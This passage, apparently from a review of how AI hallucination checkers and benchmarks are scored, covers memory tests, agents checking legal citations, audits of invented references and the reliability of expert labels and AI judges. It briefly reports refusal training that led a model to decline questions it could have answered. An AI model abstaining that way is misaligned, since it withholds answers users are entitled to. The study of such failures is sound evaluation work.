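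A weighted version of F1 can favour precision or recall. With F0.5, the usual setting for favouring precision, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.71. With F2, which favours recall, the scores swap. The right weight depends on what the reader will do with the list, but reporting precision and recall separately avoids having to choose one.

The share of correct answers has the same problem. On HaluMem's long version, Memobase and Mem0-Graph answered 33.6% and 32.4% of the questions correctly, but Memobase gave false answers to 29.5% and Mem0-Graph to 21.8%.

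HaluMem's own F1 for storage can miss made-up notes for a different reason. Its precision covers only notes on subjects that appear in the annotated facts, so a made-up note on any other subject doesn't lower the score. On the long version, MemOS gets an F1 of 82.1%, although the average accuracy of all its notes is 43.8%. Using that accuracy instead of the narrower precision would lower its F1 to about 57%.

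### When an omission misleads as much as an invention

An omission does the most damage when it makes the rest of the record misleading. In one HaluMem example, a user's health improves from "below normal" to "good" and later worsens to "poor". A record missing the last change would still list the user's health as "good", which was once true but no longer is. If the user asks for exercise advice, this omission is worse than an invented taste in music.

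A missing fact can also mislead, because readers assume the record is complete. If a profile of a minister leaves out her seat on a construction company's board, readers will assume she has no stake in building contracts. Inventing a post for her at a chess club would do less harm. So whether a fact is missing or invented doesn't determine how serious the error is. For each missing fact, a checker could ask whether adding it would change what the reader concludes or does.

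HaluMem also measures recall with facts weighted by importance. On its medium version, Mem0 stored 42.9% of the facts but had a weighted recall of 65.0%, and Chen and colleagues infer that systems of this kind favour important facts. Some of the difference comes from the scoring, however, because weighted recall gives half credit for partly stored facts and plain recall gives none.

Some omissions leave visible gaps in the dates. A careful reader would notice the gap in Solheim's reconstructed career between his last ministerial post, which ended in March 2012, and his next post, which began in January 2013. Omitting the posts he held alongside others after 2018 leaves no such gap. The instructions in Zhu's study also require agents to leave no gaps in a career and to enter "Unemployed" for years without work. An agent that misses a job could therefore falsely record the person as unemployed.

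### Counting abstentions

An agent's "I don't know" should count as an omission if the source contains the answer and as correct if it doesn't. HaluMem follows this rule. *WorldMemArena* (2026), another test of agents' memory, also separates abstentions from confident wrong answers, because they point to different faults in the system.

HaluMem still gives the same omission label to a system that says it can't remember the user's second job and to a system that names only one job when asked for both. The first response warns the user to look elsewhere, but the second doesn't. Counting stated and silent omissions separately would show how often each occurs.

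Correct abstentions can raise a weak system's score, as in DeepHalluBench's test with unanswerable questions. A program that answered "I don't know" to every HaluMem question would get 828 of 3,467 right, or 23.9%, without storing anything. Mem0's 28.1% on the long version is only about four points higher. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, a model with ordinary training on the user's history scored 36.9% overall. It got 88.8% of the unanswerable questions right but only about 21% of the others.

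Training a model to abstain can also make it answer fewer simple questions correctly. When Fang and colleagues removed refusal examples from one version's training data, its score on unanswerable questions fell from 88.4% to 0.8%, but its score on simple facts rose from 14.6% to 24.6%. This suggests that the refusal training had also made the model decline questions it could have answered. About a fifth of the hallucinations the judge reported on unanswerable questions were valid abstentions, which added some noise to the results.

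Monperrus met the same problem when one Qwen model replied that no widely recognised person had his name. He accepts that the statement is true but calls the missing biography "a different kind of failure". He leaves the model out of his ranking, although it would have tied for first if he had ranked models only by how few false claims they made.

Developers also need to know which part of the system caused the abstention. If storage lost the fact, the answering model was right to abstain, because its notes didn't contain the fact. The abstention should still count as an omission for the system as a whole, since the user didn't get an answer, but the developer should fix the storage and not change the model's willingness to abstain.

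## When the reference collection is incomplete: legal and scholarly citations

When a checker looks up a source cited in an answer and finds nothing, the source may be invented, or the collection may not contain it. A memory system that has lost a fact should answer "I don't know" rather than guess, and the checker faces a similar choice.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, June 2026) tests how AI agents handle this problem in American legal briefs. The agents rely mainly on CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The study's briefs contain 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about one in ten. Most of the missing ones use identifiers from Westlaw or Lexis, which charge for access.

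### Errors planted in real briefs

Of the benchmark's 1,300 short texts, 1,000 are excerpts from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have drafted them with ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a court decided, and a check against Westlaw found 258 of them wrong. Altogether, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain an error.

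A citation such as *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 gives the parties, the volume, the series of published decisions (the reporter), the decision's first page, and the page that supports the point (the pincite). The table shows how the researchers created each kind of error and how often two of the agents found it.

| Error | How the researchers made it | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
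| Non-existent case | Made-up reporter with random volume and page numbers | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Name or reporter citation swapped with another real case's | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Pincite changed to an earlier page of the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | One or two quoted words replaced with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented decision | Meaning of the stated rule changed by a language model, plus the 258 wrong statements | 83.2% | 66.4% |

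Five models ran in the same agent program, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. They could search CourtListener by citation or keyword, search the web, open an opinion, search its text, read selected lines, take notes, or stop to reason. After each action, the agent updated a list that marked every citation, quotation and stated rule as correct, hallucinated or pending. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Opus 4.8 in its own program with similar search tools.

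Each agent returned the passages it considered false. A passage counted as a true find if it contained a planted error or was part of one. Precision is the share of returned passages that were true finds, and recall is the share of errors in the texts that the agent found. The matching rule is generous, since an agent that returned a whole excerpt containing one error would get a perfect score for that excerpt.

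| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about three in five of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code was right much more often when it flagged something, though its different program and prompt may explain part of the gap. Search tools didn't help every model. They raised Gemini's recall from 43.5% to 66.9% but lowered its precision from 25.3% to 16.9%, perhaps because it flagged genuine citations that its searches failed to find.

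Missing data also explains much of the weakness on page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so the agents could not have determined the pincite from them, however carefully they read.

### The 132 genuine citations

The test set contains 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup can't find. The researchers never altered citations missing from the database, so any flag on these 132 is a false alarm.

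| Agent | Flagged as hallucinated | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 45 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 99 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 14 | 118 |

If an agent treated every failed lookup as proof that a citation was invented, fewer than one in five of its flags on this test set would be right. The published recall rates imply that the set has 31 planted non-existent citations, so the agent would flag those 31 and 132 genuine ones.

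Leaving a citation unflagged doesn't always mean that the agent weighed the evidence. Liu and colleagues give a breakdown only for GPT-5, which they say correctly withheld judgement on 88 of the 132. It confirmed 40 of these through other sources and left 33 pending after an inconclusive search. It never checked the other 15. (The published counts don't explain the remaining 11 citations, which are neither among the 88 nor among the 33 flagged.)

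GPT-5 confirmed, for example, the citation *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442. The lookup failed, so the agent searched the web and found a document from another federal case that cited the same decision with the same number. Google Scholar returned nothing, but the agent reasoned that an unpublished decision might be available only on Westlaw. The other case began in 2014, which makes it unlikely that a language model invented the citation.

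In another excerpt, GPT-5 looked up page 608 of a Supreme Court reporter and found nothing, because the database lists decisions by their first page. It tried page 599, found the decision, and confirmed both quotations. The database's copy had no page numbers, so GPT-5 left the pincite pending.

Claude Code often searched for the text of a decision instead of its identifier. This works when CourtListener has the case but not its Westlaw number. But it confirms only the content, so a wrong number attached to a real case could pass.

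When the researchers reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found 17 real mistakes by the briefs' own authors, such as 587 U.S. 460 instead of 567 U.S. 460. They couldn't find a few other cited cases even on Westlaw, but weren't confident that these were invented. They made flagging these cases optional, so an agent gets credit for flagging one but isn't penalized for missing it. They reviewed only GPT-5's flags, so if another agent flags a real mistake that GPT-5 missed, it still counts as a false alarm.

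### An audit of 111 million references

The researchers know which citations they altered in the legal benchmark, but nobody has that information for published papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) therefore estimates how many references are invented without deciding which ones. The audit covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large research archives (arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central).

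The audit searches for each reference's title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. According to the *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a title matches if it differs by at most three single-character edits. A longer title also matches if the difference is small relative to its length, and a title can match without its subtitle. These allowances keep misprints from counting as fabricated references. This step matched 95.1% of the references.

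Many of the others were news articles, reports or badly extracted titles. A language model removed the non-academic items, which lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%. It then extracted the titles again from the original text, and repeating the search lowered the share to 1.54%.

The last step was to search Google Scholar for works missing from both databases. A work passed if Google Scholar had a record of the document itself or at least three mentions of it elsewhere. The threshold was three mentions because Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' references. An invented work can get an entry this way. The audit found that such entries are increasing, so finding a title in a collection no longer proves that the work exists.

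Some genuine references still failed every step. To allow for them, Zhao and colleagues used November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as a baseline. Unmatched rates had been fairly stable until then, so the audit attributes the later increase to language models:

hallucinated references in a month = all references that month × (unmatched rate − baseline rate).

The calculation also adjusts for changes in which journals and conferences the papers cite. If the baseline is 0.30% and the rate rises to 0.69%, 6,900 of a million references are unmatched, and the audit counts the 3,900 above the baseline as hallucinated. This is enough to estimate how many references are invented, but any particular unmatched reference has about a 57% chance of being invented, which is too low to justify accusing an author.

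By August 2025, an estimated 0.39% of references on arXiv were hallucinated, along with 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The estimated total for 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references. Eight students also searched by hand, without language models, for 100 unmatched references from each archive. For all four archives, the share they judged invented agreed with the audit's estimate within the margin of error.

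Zhao and colleagues call the total conservative because the matching is lenient and ignores false authors, dates and journals attached to a real title. The total also leaves out real works cited for claims they don't support. But the data end in August, so the figures for the last four months of 2025 come from a fitted growth curve. Databases also need time to index new works, so some real but recent references may go unmatched. The Google Scholar search and the hand check reduce this problem but may not remove it.

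Another audit of PubMed Central found far fewer fake references than Zhao and colleagues, who estimate 8,140 for August 2025 alone. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the audit identified 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026. A stricter test for calling a reference fake could explain much of the gap, but the gap is so large that neither count is precise.

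The opposite mistake is to treat every failed match as an invention. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 citations in 50 surveys of AI research and reported that 17.0% were "phantoms". By the paper's own breakdown, 78.5% of these were real works whose citations had been garbled when software extracted them from PDFs. Only 48 citations, or 0.9% of the total, matched almost nothing. The paper's title is now *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

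### When inventions are rare, most alarms are false

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if nearly all the references are genuine. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) tested several checkers on 2,450 references, including 1,156 with a planted error and 1,023 genuine ones. Their own system, CiteTracer, found 99.8% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the genuine references.

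Suppose checkers with these error rates examine 100,000 published references, of which 300 (0.3%) are invented. This is close to the audit's rate for PubMed Central.

| Checker | Inventions found (of 300) | Genuine references flagged (of 99,700) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 299 | 3,314 | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 261 | 2,339 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 290 | 5,848 | 4.7% |

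CiteTracer finds almost every invention, but eleven of every twelve references it flags are genuine. On the benchmark, where nearly half the references had a planted error, 97.1% of its flags were right. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of references that are invented, r is the share of inventions found, and f is the share of genuine references flagged. When b is small, most flags are right only if f is smaller than about r × b. Here that means wrongly flagging fewer than about 3 genuine references in 1,000.

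The same checker is more useful on unedited drafts. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to write legal documents, 6.57% of its citations were hallucinated. At that rate, about 68% of CiteTracer's flags would be correct. A checker with a much higher false-alarm rate would be of little use even on these drafts. The Decoder reports that in tests with *CiteAudit* (2026), another citation benchmark, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the genuine references.

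An audit of computing-education papers shows how much work false alarms create. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) used automatic matching and some manual sorting to select 464 suspicious references from 113,588. After further searches by hand, they confirmed 30 of the 464 (6.5%) as hallucinated. The rest included database errors, incomplete author lists and human mistakes.

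Thirteen of the 30 were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, and all of them listed at least some invented authors. A check of titles alone would probably have accepted those 17.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search is stronger evidence that a citation is invented when the collection is more complete. Suppose 10 of 1,000 legal citations are invented and the database lacks a tenth of the real cases cited. A lookup then fails for the 10 invented citations and 99 genuine ones, so a missing citation has only a 9% chance of being invented. If a second collection contains 90% of those 99, about 10 genuine citations are still missing, and the chance rises to about 50%. The second search will often help less than this, because an obscure decision missing from one free database is likely to be missing from others too.

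If the collection is complete, an item's absence proves that it doesn't belong there. Denny and colleagues examined one reference to a paper in the proceedings of a 2025 conference. The proceedings list every paper, and this one wasn't there. Likewise, if Ilse Varnholt's name is missing from a full list of Hallin Medal winners, she didn't win the medal.

These studies suggest the following procedure for a citation.

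1. Search by identifier, such as a reporter citation or a DOI (a permanent number for a publication). If it leads to a different work, record the conflict but keep searching, since one wrong digit may be a misprint.

2. Search by title or case name, allowing for small spelling differences. If the work exists, compare its authors, date and pages with the citation. A missing author is usually carelessness, while an entirely different set of authors suggests invention.

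3. Search for the content, using a distinctive quotation or finding. This can locate a work listed under another identifier, but the identifier itself still needs checking.

4. Repeat the search in a second collection with different coverage. Give more weight to mentions from before language models came into use, and don't rely on one recent mention, which may have copied the same invention.

5. Call the work invented only if a complete record rules it out or its details are demonstrably false. Otherwise, return "unverifiable" and list the searches made.

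The drawback of a lenient verdict is that someone who invents an obscure, unpublished case will get "unverifiable" instead of "invented". But whoever cited the case should be able to produce a copy, and a court or editor can ask for one without accusing anybody. A search agent can also produce copies if it saves each document it cites.

More complete collections would leave fewer cases unsettled. Liu and colleagues contrast the United States with Canada, where a free database has generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple search of the database is enough to check whether a case exists.

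### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers know where they planted the errors, so they can measure how many a checker misses. For this reason, they also use planted errors to test human experts. In published papers, a fabrication that every checker misses is never counted. Researchers can also use planted errors to test each skill separately, as with the page-number checks that exposed the gaps in CourtListener.

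Recall on planted errors may not carry over to the errors that models make by themselves. The non-existent cases in the legal benchmark come from made-up reporters, so an agent that knows the real ones could reject them without searching. A model's own inventions can be more plausible. One output in the study cited 995 F.2d 348 for a case about grand jury subpoenas. That page exists, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

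The researchers also planted errors only in citations that CourtListener could find. Citations that models invent are not limited in this way, and checking them may require searching for obscure cases. The cases that GPT-3.5 models cited had a median of more than 500 citations from other sources, while the median for GPT-4o models was as low as 105.

Fabricated references in real papers can also be easier to catch than planted errors. Most of the planted errors in CiteTracer's benchmark change only one field, such as the year or the title. Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. It flagged 929 of them (97.1%) and marked the other 28 as uncertain. The flagged references had an average of 2.24 kinds of error each, which gave CiteTracer more than one chance to detect a problem. But the conference organisers had already spotted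 these fabrications, so the test leaves out any that were convincing enough to fool them. It also contains no genuine references, so it can't measure false alarms.

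## How far expert labels and automated judges can be trusted

Most accuracy figures for checkers come from comparing their verdicts with human labels, on the assumption that the labels are right. Human labels are usually more reliable than labels derived from a reference answer, which can mark sound answers as hallucinated, but they can also be wrong. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how often specialists label claims correctly by hiding claims with known answers among those they had to check. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

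### The hidden test

The experts were PhD students who had published and reviewed papers in their fields. Each wrote six research questions on subjects they knew well, and three deep research systems wrote reports in response. Each expert then chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five experts. Their fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

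A report can contain hundreds of claims, so the researchers sampled 621, favouring those that were central to a report's argument and those that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Of these, 143 had known answers, including 120 planted errors.

The errors were subtle. One edit swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. Another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. A third changed perseverance from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the main one.

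Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low score, because the experts' pay depended on passing the hidden test. They also reported high confidence in their verdicts. In a pilot study, one difficult claim could take hours to settle, and annotators' attention declined over long sessions. They were slower and less accurate when a report was even slightly outside their specialty, for example when a specialist in training language models checked a report on retrieval.

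### How the mix of claims affects the score

The 60.8% corresponds to 87 of the 143 claims. The test contains far more false claims than true ones, so someone could score higher by rejecting every claim. They would get at least 120 right, or 83.9%, if any verdict other than "supported" counts as a rejection, as it does when the study scores automatic checkers.

The score mainly shows that the experts accepted many planted errors, between about a quarter and a half of the 120. They caught 64 (53%) if they judged all 23 of the other claims correctly, and 87 (73%) if they got all 23 wrong.

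Their accuracy on ordinary claims could be much higher. Among the 501 claims without a planted error, the final labels mark 27.0% as unsupported. Suppose the experts accept 95% of sound claims and catch 54% of errors. Their accuracy on those 501 claims would be

0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.54 = 0.84.

The same people would score about 61% on the hidden test and 84% on the rest. The 84% figure depends on an assumed rate for sound claims, and natural errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

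The sample deliberately contains more doubtful claims than a random one would, and the 27.0% includes claims that the evidence leaves undecided, so it isn't a typical hallucination rate for research reports either.

### Revising labels before scoring

If experts make this many mistakes, a checker can lose points for correct verdicts. Huang and colleagues therefore let the checker dispute the labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score.

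1. Experts label every claim and give reasons. This is the first version of the benchmark.

2. A checker gives its own verdict on every claim, with evidence.

3. Where the checker disagrees with a label, an auditor compares its evidence with the reasons for the existing label. The auditor can be a person or another AI agent.

4. If the checker has the stronger case, the auditor changes the label.

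5. The researchers score the checker against the revised labels.

In the study, the experts audited disputes over their own labels. The table shows how often the labels on the 143 hidden claims were right after each round.

| Round | Checker that disputed the labels | Labels right on the hidden test | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
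| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | About 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article by members of the team, attributes the gain to a difference between the two tasks. An expert who starts from nothing has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor only has to compare two cases that have already been made.

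Scoring after the revision favors the checker that raised the disputes, because the revision can raise its score but not lower it. Suppose a checker disagrees with 20 of 100 labels and the auditor sides with it on eight. Its score rises from 80 to 88. If the checker and the experts made the same mistake on five other claims, nobody disputes those labels, and the checker's five wrong answers still count as correct.

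### Did the experts just follow the machine?

Experts might accept a checker's wrong explanation because it is fluent and detailed. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown that helps test this. Its totals match those of the first audit, and the table converts its percentages into counts.

| Expert's first label | Checker's verdict | Label after the audit | Hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
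| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

Experts changed their label in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the checker was right, but in only 4 of the 23 where they were right and the checker was wrong. They ended up with 115 correct labels (80.4%), compared with the 104 (72.7%) they would have had by copying the checker's verdicts throughout. At least in this round, they were clearly weighing the evidence.

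As a precaution, the researchers told the experts that both sides made mistakes and did not reveal how good each checker was. From the second audit on, they also required experts to write their own reasons for any change. In a separate test, a label changed only if a second AI agent agreed with the expert. This requirement barely affected accuracy, which rose from 86% to 88% after the second audit and fell from 90.9% to 90.2% after the third.

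However, the breakdown covers only the weakest of the three checkers, whose mistakes may have been the easiest to recognise. A stronger checker makes fewer mistakes, but its justifications for them may be more convincing. The study also has no comparison group of experts who rechecked the claims without new evidence, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look.

The audits could also have made the experts more suspicious in general, which would raise their score on a test made up mostly of errors. The final labels are evidence against this, since 73% of the unaltered claims are labeled as supported.

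A single audit can't correct the 16 claims that both sides got wrong, because a label is disputed only when the two sides disagree. Only a different checker can expose these mistakes. After the third audit, 13 of the 143 labels were still wrong.

For future versions, the researchers plan to use AI agents as the main auditors and to bring experts back once updates have changed about 5% of the labels. In their tests, an agent that audited another agent's verdicts always produced more accurate labels than the audited agent had alone. But when AI agents both raise and settle disputes, the only continuous check on them is the hidden test, whose claims are mostly of one kind.

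### A checker that reads widely

DeepFact-Eval, the checker in the last two rounds, checks whole sentences and reads the surrounding report for context. It plans several searches to cover the relevant literature, keeps up to 40 sources, and summarises them. If a detail needed for the verdict is missing, it searches the documents again with follow-up questions. It then gives a verdict with a written explanation.

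The next table compares it with older checkers on the 621 test claims. The published scores together imply that about 61% of these claims are supported, which gives the share of unsupported claims rejected.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | About 80% | Not given |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | About 76% | $1.16 |
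| The same, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | About 56% | $0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | About 22% | $0.18 |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | About 59% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | About 80% | Negligible |

Accepting every claim would have scored about 61%, more than FIRE or SAFE scored. Both checkers read only search-result snippets, so they often miss evidence that supports a claim. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team turned into a checker, errs in the other direction by accepting nearly every claim.

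The older methods score poorly partly because of how the test combines their verdicts. They split a sentence into facts, and the sentence fails if any fact fails. A checker that accepts each sound fact 85% of the time would pass only 44% of sound sentences with five facts (0.85 to the power of 5). SAFE's 40.6% is close to that, so it may still judge single facts fairly well.

The published paper gives DeepFact-Eval a lead of 24.9 points over the best older fact-checker, FIRE, and 14.3 points over the best research agent.

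DeepFact-Eval's lead may come partly from how the labels were revised. It was used to challenge labels in two of the three audits, and each successful challenge changed a label to match its verdict. Huang and colleagues did not use GPT-Researcher, FIRE or SAFE in this way because none of them did better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden test. That result supports the ranking, but the size of the lead remains doubtful.

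Collections that DeepFact-Eval did not help label are a fairer test of it. It agreed with 159 of 188 labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and with 164 of 200 in Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from chatbot answers. In ExpertQA, where specialists had labelled answers to their own questions, it agreed with only 110 of 200.

The researchers argue that many of these disagreements are mistakes in the collections. Experts relabelled 30 of the disputed ExpertQA claims without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. This is strong evidence, because DeepFact-Eval's explanations could not have swayed them. The evidence from SciFact is weaker. Experts could settle ten of the disputes they reviewed, and sided with the original label on six and with DeepFact-Eval on four. The estimate that DeepFact-Eval is 94.7% accurate on SciFact is generous. It counts 12 more of the system's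 verdicts as correct only because the evidence in the collection didn't justify the original labels, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

### When the cited source isn't enough

DeepFact-Eval uses the widest scope of evidence, all the literature it can find. Huang and colleagues call a sentence supported only if at least one source backs every part of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part. A claim can match its citation and still fail because the source is out of date or the agent chose the one study that agreed with the claim. Huang and colleagues' list of errors includes a report that cites a favourable trial and ignores a later analysis that found no effect across many trials.

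One SciFact claim is that drugs for attention deficit disorder don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. SciFact labels the claim supported because the study it comes from found no increase. DeepFact-Eval rejected it because newer research with longer follow-up found a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. A checker that read only the original study would have missed this newer evidence.

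A cited paper can also misdescribe earlier work. One report said that some researchers had trained a model to score long texts, and it cited a paper that describes their work this way. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim. The human expert looked up the original work and found that the researchers had used existing language models as judges, without training any.

*DREAM* (2026) also favours a wider search. Its evaluator is an agent with its own tools, and in controlled tests it was more sensitive to outdated and false content than existing benchmarks were.

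But when checkers judge a claim only against its cited source, they can compare their readings of the same page, and the right verdict stays the same next year. If they search the whole literature instead, the verdict depends on what they find, which sources they consider more credible, and the date. They can also mistake related evidence for a contradiction. In the drug example, the newer research covers a broader range of conditions, including high blood pressure, so it doesn't directly contradict a claim about serious events.

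A wider search is also expensive, at $1.16 per claim or $232 for a report of 200 claims. Checking ten claims at a time would reduce this to $42, but the checker would then miss almost half of the unsupported claims.

A checker can first compare every claim with its citation, then search more widely only for evidence on the claims that the report's conclusion depends on. If a claim passes the first check but fails the second, the cited source supports it but is wrong, outdated or unrepresentative, and the writer needs to look for better evidence.

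### Can a judge tell which version is worse?

Many evaluations ask a judge for an overall score without checking individual claims. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores fall when a report or an agent's run gets worse. Their benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs, each with an original and a copy containing one added error.

To make a pair, the researchers took a run or report by a strong agent and confirmed that a particular kind of error was absent at a chosen point. A language model then rewrote that step or passage to introduce the error and changed nothing else. Automatic filters removed copies with no real change or with broken formatting. Two annotators then confirmed that the copy contained the error, that the original didn't, and that the edit had caused no other serious damage. Their agreement score was 0.86. They had an easier task than the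 experts in the hidden test because they saw both versions side by side with the changes highlighted.

The 17 kinds of error range from serious to trivial. One edit to an agent's notes adds a made-up Congressional Budget Office finding about taxpayers' mistakes. Another swaps two citation numbers in a report, and a third replaces the selenium compound selenate with selenite. A fourth only changes "admits" to "admit".

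The judge scores each version separately and is right if the original gets the higher score. The best results among 14 models were 45.7% for errors in reasoning (GPT-OSS-120B), 54.5% for errors in using search tools and their results (GPT-5.3-Codex), and 47.5% for errors in reports (also GPT-5.3-Codex). The table shows which kinds of error three of the judges detected.

| Error | Pairs | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
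|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the wrong tool | 11 | 63.6% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Search request or result doesn't fit the question | 67 | 59.7% | 55.2% | 49.3% |
| Claim during the run has the wrong source or none | 54 | 46.3% | 37.0% | 51.9% |
| Notes invent evidence or leave it out | 71 | 19.7% | 33.8% | 21.1% |
| Report has false facts, wrong citations or missing evidence | 83 | 51.8% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
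| Report contradicts itself or is poorly organised | 29 | 55.2% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

The judges were best at detecting a wrong tool, although only 11 pairs tested this. They were worst at detecting when an agent's notes invented or omitted evidence. GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest judge overall, scored the original higher in only 14 of the 71 pairs with this kind of error.

These percentages count a tie as a miss, so a judge that always gave both versions the same score would get 0%, not 50%. Qwen3-32B got 0.0% on the 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it nearly always gave equal scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, one altered sentence in a long run may not justify a lower score, and a judge could detect the grammar mistake and reasonably not lower the score for it. The percentages don't show how often a judge scored the damaged version higher, which would be a much worse failure than a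 tie.

Giving the judge only the step or passage in question helped a lot, as the next table shows for judges that scored several qualities separately.

| Judge | Reasoning: whole run | Reasoning: single step | Report: whole text | Report: single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
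| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

This supports checking claims one at a time, but the gain may be smaller in practice. The researchers already knew where the error was, whereas a working checker has to examine every passage and may flag sound ones by mistake. Checking small pieces also hides some faults, since judges were better at detecting that a report had drifted off topic when they were given the whole report.

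The way the question was asked also affected the judges' results. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged single report passages, asking for separate scores on qualities such as relevance and factual accuracy raised its result from 23.2% to 56.9%. On single reasoning steps, the same change made no difference to Gemini and lowered Qwen3-32B's result from 34.3% to 21.4%. In the most accurate setups, which were among the most expensive, the judge compared the damaged and undamaged versions directly and wrote out its reasoning. Direct comparison also helped the experts in Audit-then-Score, but someone evaluating a new report has no undamaged copy to compare it with.

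REFLECT's low scores are compatible with the much higher agreement between HalluHard's judge and human labels, because the judges do different tasks. HalluHard's judge decides whether a retrieved text supports one claim, while most of REFLECT's judges have to give a long document a score that reflects one small flaw. Low REFLECT scores are therefore a reason for caution about overall quality scores, but weaker evidence against verdicts on single claims checked against the source.

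### How a judge's mistakes distort a hallucination rate

Even a fairly accurate judge can misstate how much an agent invents. If b is the true share of unsupported claims, r the share of those that the judge rejects, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects, then

reported rate = r × b + f × (1 − b).

DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 flags about 76% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 12% of supported ones. If 10% of an agent's claims are unsupported, it will flag 0.76 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.90 = 18.4% of all claims, nearly twice the true rate. If a developer halves the unsupported claims to 5%, the flagged rate falls only to 15.2%, an apparent improvement of about a sixth.

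Anyone who knows r and f can work backwards:

b = (reported rate − f) / (r − f).

For the first agent, this gives (0.184 − 0.12) / (0.76 − 0.12) = 0.10. But r and f depend on the claims being checked. Most of the errors in the hidden test were subtle edits, and a judge may catch more of the cruder fabrications in ordinary reports. If r or f also differs between two agents, for example because one writes longer sentences, the reported rates can rank the agents in the wrong order.

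Checking a sample of each agent's claims by hand would give separate values of r and f for each agent. The checkers should first label the claims on their own, then review their labels with the judge's evidence, since experts working alone missed so many planted errors. Comparing the two sets of labels would show researchers which labels the evidence changed and whether the changes were right.
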